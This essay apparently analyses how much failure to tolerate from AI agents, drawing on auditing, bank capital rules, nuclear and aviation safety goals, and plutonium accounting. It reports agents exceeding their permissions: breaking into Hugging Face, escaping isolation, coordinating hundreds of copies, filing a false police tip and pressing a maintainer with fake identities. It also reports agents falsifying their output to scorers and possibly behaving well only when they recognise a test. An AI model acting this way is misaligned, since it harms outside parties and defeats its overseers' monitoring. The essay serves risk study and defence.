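| Made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September |
| Broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Sent police a false tip about a murder (Claude) | 18 July | Late September |

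Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, has compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Developers usually need time to investigate before they publish, so they probably noticed many of these failures sooner.

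OpenAI had several chances to act before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents got out again on 8 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to a faster response. Knight Capital's 97 emails could also have led to a faster response.

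Agents are not yet good at flagging their own mistakes. After an agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it how confident it was. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did. But on GAIA, the study's set of general research tasks, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. A company that asks a person to check only the tasks an agent is unsure about will miss many mistakes.

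OpenAI's tests of its ordinary safeguards are more encouraging. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. It also ran records of the attack through the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These were preliminary experiments by a company with an interest in the result, and OpenAI already knew what kind of attack the reviewer had to catch. The reduction would still be substantial if it held up in ordinary use.

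### Who repaired the damage and who bore it

Most of the recorded failures did little lasting harm. The Philadelphia police told reporters they had flagged the false murder tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, according to Geo News. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. In the July attack, Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and a change that agents proposed to its code never reached its products. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised parts of its systems. New credentials prevent further access but do not undo the copying of private code.

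The condition that whoever accepts the risk should also bear it was met much less fully. OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much freedom to give the agents and stood to benefit from the test results, while Hugging Face, the police and the operators of government websites had to deal with the consequences. OpenAI had accepted a risk on behalf of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. OpenAI did bear some of the consequences, as it had to rebuild its systems and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

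A bank that uses an agent to make its own payments has a stronger reason to be careful, because it will bear most ordinary losses. After the Hugging Face attack, several large and mid-sized American banks restricted which systems their agents could access and how long the agents could run, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They also kept passwords and activity records where the agents could not reach them. These limits partly meet the conditions, since an agent with less access and less time can do less damage before somebody checks its work. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who said that no bank had yet suffered such an incident.

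### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the few counts of unsanctioned actions that also gives the number of runs. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and the rate differed greatly between models:

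| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It found no evidence of real-world harm and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI judged that in several cases the agents narrowly failed and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance.

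The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a company's own agents would misbehave. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

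Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The failures are therefore not independent, and the 122 runs contain less information than 122 separate trials would. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence of safety. Even if their 44 runs were independent and the models equally reliable, their true failure rate could be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence.

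### Why test results may not carry over

An auditor who draws 59 invoices at random assumes that the clerk handled them the same way as the rest. That assumption may not hold when testing an AI agent, because the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that in one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. In another, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a model concluded that its target was real and stopped. If an agent is more reckless when it thinks it is in a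 simulation, tests may overstate how often it would cause harm in ordinary use.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing will be a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%, and it will pass a 59-item test about 74% of the time, instead of the intended 5% of the time. A larger sample would only measure the misleading 0.5% more precisely. The incidents of 2026 do not show an agent behaving well because it had recognised a test, but a company that relies on a clean test has to consider the possibility.

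Auditors have a similar problem when staff know which invoices will be examined. They can solve it by choosing the invoices after the staff have finished the work. A company could likewise sample records of its agents' ordinary use. This gives a more representative estimate, but the company finds a failure only after the agent has acted on a real system.

Developers also change their models. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the research model. A test that found no problems early in that run would have been poor evidence about the finished model. The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's experiments suggests that changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing the model.

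Even an unchanged agent may get different results on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored the consistency of the results as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. Consistency was modest for all the models, and larger models were often only as consistent as smaller ones, or less so. Some models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

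The study covers only two sets of tasks, and connecting the models to their tools differently might give better results. But its findings are a good reason not to treat an agent like an invoice-matching program, which auditors test once and then rely on for years.

### Compared with human staff

Companies that replace a clerk with an agent don't need the agent to be perfect. Employees also make mistakes and collude, and Leeson and Kerviel both evaded controls for long periods. No figures from 2026 show whether agents are worse than staff in the same job. AISI gave agents a difficult exercise with open internet access and no rule against deceiving outsiders. It did not give employees the same exercise, and some of them might have cheated too.

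Agents leave far better records than employees do. The METR investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning agents wrote as they worked, and many agents explicitly set out their plans to cheat. Barings had no comparable record of Leeson's thinking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for incidents and picked out 9.2 million for closer review.

Agents can try to falsify these records. In more than 7% of the transcripts that the METR investigators examined, an agent had falsified some of the recorded output. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes these as small experiments that were easy to notice. Kerviel's 947 fictitious trades deceived his colleagues for much longer. The agents' falsifications were mostly aimed at the automated scorer and rarely seemed intended to deceive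 people, and the investigators did not see any agent alter the original source of the transcripts. OpenAI likewise found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors used.

A full record helps only if somebody reads it. The METR investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the batch that contained the January break-in.

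People have the clear advantage of being harder to recruit. A clerk who wants to steal must find a colleague willing to risk prison and a career, and worry that the colleague will report the scheme. The OpenAI agents gathered about 700 participants within three days of the first message, and some joined even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Copies of the same model have had the same training, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade many others. The threat of punishment also does not apply to agents in the same way. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police a false report, but Geo News points out that the law refers to "a person".

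## Can detection and correction be enough when harm cannot be undone?

No later check can undo a leak of medical records or recover a payment that a thief has already spent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that detection and correction cannot make such harm acceptable at any price, so a company has to prevent it. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary. Their argument about a single agent is in the first of six chapters. All their numbers are illustrative values chosen to be plausible, not estimates from a real system.

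Nagaraj and Lee build on guidance that American regulators gave banks in 2011 about the risk of faulty models. Regulators replaced it in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves how to control agents.

### How bank capital absorbs losses

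Suppose a bank lends $1 billion in equal loans. In an average year 2% of the borrowers default, and the bank fails to recover 40% of what they owe. Its *expected loss* is

probability of default × share lost × amount owed = 2% × 40% × $1 billion = $8 million

The bank treats this as a cost of doing business and covers it with the interest it charges and money it sets aside. In a recession, it might lose $50 million. Its *capital*, which is mostly shareholders' money, absorbs the extra $42 million, so the bank can still repay its depositors.

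*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains how the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calculates the capital banks must hold. They must hold enough that losses exceed it on average only once in a thousand years. The committee chose a level this high, 99.9%, partly because banks may misjudge how many borrowers will default. It did not require enough capital to cover the loss of every loan at once, because it considered such a loss highly unlikely and holding that much capital inefficient. Bank capital, like reasonable assurance, gives high but not absolute protection, but supervisors have specified the level of protection as a number.

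### Why agents have no equivalent of capital

Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why a company cannot hold anything like capital against the harm its agents do.

Loan losses are all measured in money, so one reserve can cover their total. An agent might leak a password, pay the wrong supplier and break a regulation in a single session, and these harms have no common unit. A company could put a price on each leaked record, but Nagaraj and Lee object that this would hide a value judgement inside a constant.

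A dollar of capital also absorbs a dollar of loss wherever it arises, but safeguards are not interchangeable. Review cannot restore a deleted file, and a backup does not help with a leaked password. Each added unit of the same safeguard also helps less. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an extra unit of review initially reduces a measure of large losses by $4,056, but by only $589 once there is already a lot of review.

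Capital also works only if a later payment can make up for the loss. Nagaraj and Lee consider this the most serious difference, because a company's reserves cannot make leaked data secret again.

This last reason is convincing for a death or a leaked medical history, but much less so for the irreversible event in their simulation, a mistaken transfer out of the company, typically of $80,000. The company cannot get the money back, but it could cover the loss from a reserve of that size, as a bank does when a borrower defaults. The harm may therefore be reversible even though the transfer is not, unless the loss ruins the company or falls on somebody it cannot compensate.

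### Probability, severity and reach

To measure an agent's risk, Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula for loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes, by the formula from the earlier 200-step example. *Severity* is the damage that remains after any repair. Repair requires somebody to detect the action in time and be able to reverse it. *Reach* is the number of accounts, records or systems the action can affect, including those the agent has permission to use but normally does not use, since an attacker may make it use them.

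Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking a harmful action that does $500 of damage to each of ten accounts. The company detects 80% of such actions in time and repairs 90% of those, so on average it recovers 72% of the damage. The expected harm is 2% × ($500 × 28%) × 10, or $28. If repair is impossible, the expected harm is $100, however quickly the company detects the action.

Nagaraj and Lee also claim that, when the risk per step is small, doubling the number of steps between reviews more than doubles the probability of harm, but under their formula it slightly less than doubles. At a risk of 0.4% per step, the chance of at least one harmful action is 4.7% in 12 steps and 9.2% in 24. The risk could grow faster if agents behaved worse the longer they worked, but the formula holds the risk per step constant. The error does not affect their theorem.

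### When an attack worsens everything at once

Multiplying three averages gives the wrong answer if the factors rise and fall together. For example, an attacker might trick an agent into taking a harmful action, suppress the logs that would reveal it, and use the agent's permissions to reach more accounts.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, in which an agent served a company's customers. An attack occurred in 3% of sessions. It raised the risk of a financially harmful action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25% and multiplied the agent's reach by 2.5. At those rates, an attack raises the chance of at least one harmful action in a session from 5% to 91%.

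Treating the factors as independent gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The average in the simulation was $1,775, more than twice as much. Although attacks were rare, they occurred in 98% of the 5,000 worst sessions.

### Quantiles and expected shortfall

Companies can measure rare losses in two ways. A *quantile*, which banks call value-at-risk, is the loss that only a chosen share of cases, such as 1%, will exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases.

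Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million in a session and otherwise loses nothing. The 99% quantile is zero, because more than 99% of sessions lose nothing, but the expected shortfall is $500,000. If the possible loss rises to $100 million, the quantile is still zero and the expected shortfall is $50 million.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation without any controls, the 99% quantile of losses was about $17,000, and the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions) was about $166,000. Those sessions therefore contributed about $1,660 of the $1,775 average loss across all sessions, or 94%. When Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 and added more review and more measures to reverse or contain the agent's actions, the quantile fell below the limit but the expected shortfall never did.

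For this reason, the Basel Committee of bank supervisors replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall as its measure of trading losses after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), the committee admits that value-at-risk had ignored losses with a probability below 1%. This gave banks an incentive to hold investments that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose a great deal in a crisis. An auditor who dismisses a one-in-200 chance of a $500 million error as remote is making a similar mistake. Expected shortfall takes account of such a loss, but somebody still has to estimate the size and probability of an event that may never have happened.

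### A fleet that shares one model

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of agents, looking only at losses a company could recover. A single agent needed the equivalent of $2,245 in capital against its large losses. With 256 independent agents, few had a bad session at the same time, so the requirement fell to $153 each. When all 256 ran on the same AI model, the requirement was $782 each, or about $200,000 for the fleet instead of $39,000.

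The paper concludes that a fleet on one model gets essentially no benefit from diversification. Its figures are less extreme, since $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs. The result also depends on how strongly the agents' failures were assumed to be linked. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined one attack. That incident is better evidence that copies of the same model can fail together than the simulation is.

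### The theorem

Nagaraj and Lee's main result, Theorem 1.6, concerns a company that can spend as much as it likes on review and on measures that reverse or contain an agent's actions, but has no preventive control against catastrophe. Prevention here means making an action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send money outside the company.

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in a session under the worst attack that the company considers, and let *L* be the least that a catastrophe can cost. If the company measures expected shortfall over the worst share *a* of sessions, then however much it spends,

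expected shortfall ≥ *L* × min(1, *p* / *a*)

If the right-hand side is above the company's limit, no amount of review or reversal is enough.

The proof assumes that the company has added enough review and reversal to eliminate ordinary losses, but that neither safeguard affects catastrophes. In the example, *p* is about 0.59% and *a* is 1%, so 59% of the worst sessions contain a catastrophe. Each catastrophe costs at least $50,000, so the average loss in those worst sessions is at least $29,708, almost twelve times the $2,500 limit. The simulated average was higher, at $147,979, because catastrophes usually cost more than the minimum.

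A company can do this calculation before it builds the agent, if it has reasonable estimates of *p* and *L*. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem requires prevention only where harm is both irreversible and large enough to exceed the company's limit. If an agent emails the wrong colleague and the worst result is $50 of wasted time, for example, the bound cannot exceed $50.

### Can review stop a catastrophe?

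The theorem depends on the assumption that review cannot stop a catastrophe. If neither safeguard affects a loss, it follows almost immediately that more of either will not reduce it. Nagaraj and Lee state the assumption openly and concede that it describes how a particular system is built, so a company has to defend it for each system.

Their own simulation does not satisfy it. Its reviewers examine the most suspicious actions and block 90% of the harmful ones they examine, including catastrophic transfers. Enough review lowers the chance of a catastrophe to below one in 1,000 sessions, but measures to reverse or contain actions do not change that chance.

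If review blocks a share *q* of catastrophes, Nagaraj and Lee accept that the theorem's bound must be multiplied by (1 − *q*). The simulated shortfall falls by the same proportion if reviewers are equally likely to miss large and small catastrophes:

| Catastrophes that review blocks | Theorem's lower bound | Simulated expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $29,708 | $147,979 |
| 90% | $2,971 | $14,798 |
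| 99% | $297 | $1,480 |

At a 90% block rate, both figures still exceed the $2,500 limit, so Nagaraj and Lee's practical conclusion holds for these numbers. Reviewers in the simulation also become overloaded when many actions look suspicious at once, so they would block less than 90% overall. But review could meet the limit if it stopped more than about 98% of catastrophes, which is a demanding standard but does not mean that review cannot work at any budget.

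Part of the difficulty is terminology. Nagaraj and Lee call review a detective control, whereas accountants class approval before an action as preventive. If "detective" covers only checks after the action, the theorem holds but is unsurprising, since such checks cannot undo irreversible harm. A check before the action can prevent that harm, but its reliability depends on how often it fails.

### A tolerance for catastrophe remains

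Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 sessions. For a company with a million sessions a year, this would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year, and review alone would leave about 660. They acknowledge that such a limit is not a meaningful safeguard at that scale and say the company should make the catastrophe impossible.

Yet they keep the one-in-1,000 limit when they calculate the cheapest acceptable combination of controls. That combination relies heavily on prevention, even though a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review. It removes 99.1% of catastrophic harm, mainly because of the $2,500 limit on expected shortfall. If the other 0.9% represents catastrophic actions that still succeed, the company could have about 50 a year under the worst attack in the calculation. This is far fewer than 660, but the company is still accepting a failure rate, as an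 auditor does with a tolerable deviation rate.

The calculation also leaves out the attack that Nagaraj and Lee consider most realistic, a coordinated campaign that makes every factor moderately worse. When they tested this campaign against an earlier set of controls, every measure of harm rose to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its limit.

### Preventive controls also fail

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents got out of an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. Isolation is a preventive control, and this one failed, so a company that says its controls make an action impossible needs evidence for that. For example, an agent that has no permission to transfer money may still find the password of someone who does.

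A company also has to know which actions are irreversible before it can block them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assumes that a company can determine in advance, from the agent's tools, how reversible a task is. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, show why this can be difficult. In their experiments, restoring the saved copy of a file undid an agent's edit but also erased changes that somebody else had made since. Dropping a database table that an agent had created could also destroy a row that another person had added, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted.

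They also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility, with help from AI. Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The review kept 75 ratings, moved 67 tools to a less reversible class and moved six to a more reversible one. It was not an independent check, and neither set of ratings is necessarily correct. But a company that had relied on the draft ratings might have let its agents take actions that a reviewer would have classed as irreversible.

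Simple rules for when an agent must ask permission can miss harmful actions too. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have paused 18 of these actions, and one based on severity would have paused nine. Their rule, which also considers what the agent has read earlier in the session, would have paused all 29. To pause the 11 that the read/write rule missed, it had to treat a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

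These failures are a better argument for adding a second barrier than for relying on detection, which cannot undo irreversible harm. Suppose an agent attempts a catastrophic transfer in 0.59% of a million sessions, or 5,900 times. A barrier that fails once in 1,000 attempts lets through about six. If a person using a separate system must also approve each transfer and stops 90% of the bad ones, fewer than one gets through on average. This calculation assumes the two barriers fail independently, but an agent that can get past the first may also be good at deceiving the person at the second.

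Some preventive controls are also much easier to test than a reviewer. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than one catastrophe in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, but an auditor can check that an agent's account cannot send money by inspecting its permissions and attempting a transfer. The result holds only while nobody changes the settings, and the company still has to keep the agent from getting the passwords to other accounts.

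### What prevention costs

Forbidding an action means giving up its benefits. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools in their draft. They put 333 in the most harmless class, which covers tools that only read information, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. Banning that last class would therefore remove more than half of the tools that let an agent change anything. The loss in practice could be larger or smaller, because the count does not measure how often agents use each tool.

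A company can require approval for an action instead of banning it. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about one action in five. The simple read-or-write rule would have required it almost as often. People who receive so many requests may start approving them without reading them, and the company then loses time without gaining much protection.

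Letting agents take reversible actions alone can reduce the number of approval requests. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes such a system for responding to cyberattacks. The agent may isolate an email or end a live session, but a person must authorise it to wipe data or destroy a credential. The agent must also supply a script that would reverse each action it proposes. This keeps much of the benefit of a fast response, but waiting for approval can also cause irreversible harm. An attacker who is copying customer records may finish during a ten-minute wait.

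A company can sometimes keep an action reversible long enough to check it. If it holds every outgoing payment for 24 hours, a reviewer can still cancel a mistaken one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning such measures before an agent starts work and judging them by their consequences, since cancelling a command does not remove data that somebody has already copied. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. Adjusting the checks in this way is more flexible than mandatory prevention, and it suits valuable actions whose worst result the company can tolerate.

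Suppose a company lets an agent make a million transfers a year without approval. This saves $3 per transfer, or $3 million in total, but ten transfers go wrong at a cost of $250,000 each, or $2.5 million. If the company is risking its own money and can survive a bad year, it might reasonably accept the risk. The Basel Committee made a similar judgement when it decided that banks need not hold capital against the loss of every loan.

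That reasoning fails if the $250,000 belongs to somebody else, or if the harm is a death. The case for mandatory prevention is strongest where the people who would be harmed did not agree to the risk and no payment could compensate them.

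## How do nuclear power and aviation decide how much failure to accept?

Governments license reactors and airliners even though a meltdown or a crash can do harm of this kind, so regulators have had to decide how often one may happen. The more harm a failure would do, the less often they permit it. American nuclear regulators call their standard "reasonable assurance", a phrase they used before Congress applied it to company accounts.

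### Reasonable assurance in nuclear law

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor may operate only if the regulator finds that it will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to decide what is adequate. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court said that reasonable assurance was enough for a construction permit, but that the regulator had to make a definitive finding of safety before the reactor could run. The company built at its own risk, because the regulator could not treat the money already spent as a reason to let the reactor run.

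In 1973 Ralph Nader and other campaigners asked the commission to shut down several reactors, because nobody could guarantee that emergency cooling would work after a major loss of coolant. The commission refused, saying it did not claim that "assurance" was absolute. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (1975), upheld the refusal.

The commission relied on *defence in depth*, which combined cautious design, devices that detect and contain faults, and backup systems. Its design criteria required emergency cooling to work even if one component failed and either the plant's own power or the outside supply was missing. Company law also uses the term "reasonable assurance", but the commission attached specific engineering requirements to it, whereas company managers mostly choose their own controls.

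Courts have accepted some risk under this standard. The Environmental Law Reporter (1976) records that the D.C. Circuit let a plant keep its design after builders found an inactive geological fault beneath it. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the court accepted a small increase in background radiation.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission may consider cost only when requiring more than adequate protection. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule on modifying existing plants because it let the commission consider cost when deciding what adequate protection meant. The court held that the commission must identify and impose the precautions that adequate protection requires, regardless of cost. The commission may also order further improvements and use a strict cost-benefit test to choose them. The court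 added that adequate protection almost certainly would not mean "zero risk". The commission rewrote its rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

*A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both tiers. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC did not weigh the cost when it ordered American plants to prepare emergency measures, but it used a cost-benefit analysis to justify stronger vents for some containment buildings.

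A prudent manager can reject a control that costs more than it saves, but a reactor's owner must accept any control that adequate protection requires, whatever it costs. The ruling still leaves the commission to decide how much risk is compatible with adequate protection, which the commission has described as a case-by-case finding. That decision is not purely technical, even though it excludes cost.

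### One core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has numerical safety goals, although they are not licence conditions. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how the NRC reached them. Since 1986, its goal has been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. If other accidents kill five in 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents should kill no more than one in 2 million. The NRC applies the same 0.1% to cancer deaths.

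These risks are hard to calculate, so the commission also uses a simpler benchmark: damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The United States had 94 operating reactors in March 2026, according to the EIA's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States*. If each one only just met the benchmark, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be

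94 × 1/10,000 = 0.0094 a year, or one every 106 years

The chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 31%. The plants the NRC sampled did better than its health goals required, so the actual risk is probably lower.

Core damage also need not harm the public if the containment building holds. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that containment fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. At that rate, the fleet would have a large release of radioactive material about once every 1,060 years.

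The committee had wanted to adjust further for consequences. Its 1980 trial proposal gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If this coefficient is an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. The commission's final health goals have no such weighting.

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure these rates directly, so they calculate them from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 50,000 years. If a flood or a shared fault disables both generators in one of every 200 outages, the plant loses all power about once in 4,000 years, however reliable each generator is on its own.

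Engineers call this method *probabilistic risk assessment*. In 1990 the NRC considered the results too uncertain to use as licensing standards, but it has since become more willing to rely on them. Such assessments are central to an optional licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Unlike a pump failure, sabotage is timed to do the most damage.

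### Aviation's scale

Aviation regulators divide failures of an airliner's systems into classes by severity, and set a limit for each. American and European guidance uses roughly this scale:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, and perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
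| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

European guidance explains where the last figure came from. Accident records suggested about one serious accident in a million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. Bishop's example implied an airliner fleet flying about 50 million hours a year. If every aircraft only just met the limit for all 100 failures, the fleet would have about five such accidents a year.

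Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, even if the manufacturer calculates that it will happen less than once in a billion hours. This protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main part does. The probability of losing both rises to one in 20 million per hour, fifty times the limit for a catastrophe. The manufacturer must therefore justify how often mechanics inspect the backup as well as how reliable it is.

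Aviation regulators require more checking of the software development process when the consequences of an error would be worse. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. Meeting more objectives makes an error less likely but does not establish a failure rate. Regulators do not ask for a failure rate for software because it would have to be too small to prove by testing.

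### "As low as reasonably practicable"

In Britain, an employer must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a £600,000 barrier would eliminate a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 20 people, at a plant with 25 years left to run. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is

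20 × £2 million × 25 / 10,000 = £100,000

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the barrier because it costs six times its benefit. Under the British test, the company must build it unless that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No statute sets the ratio that counts as grossly disproportionate, but regulators expect it to rise with the risk. If the limit were ten times the benefit, the company would have to build the barrier.

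British regulators also use numerical limits. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggested that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable. It considered a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. It also suggested a limit of one in 5,000 a year for the risk of a single accident that kills at least 50 people.

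The nuclear regulator's targets are stricter for larger accidents. For the chance of an accident at a site killing 100 or more people, its upper level is one in 100,000 a year and its objective is one in 10 million a year. As Zheng and colleagues emphasise, an operator that meets the objective must still make reasonably practicable improvements.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop its rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and rely on explicit dose limits instead. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that officials blamed the rule for open-ended and subjective demands at very low doses, and said the change would preserve reasonable assurance. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned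 Scientists, who objected that workers and the public could receive higher doses to save the industry money.

A fixed limit is easier to design for, as the NRC says, but an operator that has met it has less reason to make cheap improvements. Zheng and colleagues see the same danger in accident goals. Japanese operators already estimate core-damage rates of between one in 100,000 and one in a million per reactor-year, so they could meet the usual target of one in 10,000 without improving anything. The researchers also warn that operators might adjust their calculations to meet a stricter target.

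### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors apply bookkeeping to a catastrophic loss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Plant operators measure what they hold, receive and send out, and inspectors verify the records. At the end of each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

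In a plant that dissolves used fuel to recover its plutonium, the result is almost never the zero an accountant would expect. Scales, chemical samples and volume measurements are all slightly inaccurate, and some material sticks to pipes or leaves in the waste. Inspectors have to decide whether a shortfall is larger than these errors can explain.

The IAEA decides how much missing nuclear material matters by considering what someone could do with it. Its *significant quantity* is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a nuclear bomb could be made, allowing for material lost in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which some critics consider too high because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

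The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is the same at every plant, whereas an auditor's materiality threshold grows with the size of the company. The IAEA also bases its detection deadlines on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. Its traditional goal was to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

When inspectors test the balance, they may miss a diversion or raise a false alarm. In planning inspections, the IAEA has used a detection probability of 90% where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. It has usually kept the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less.

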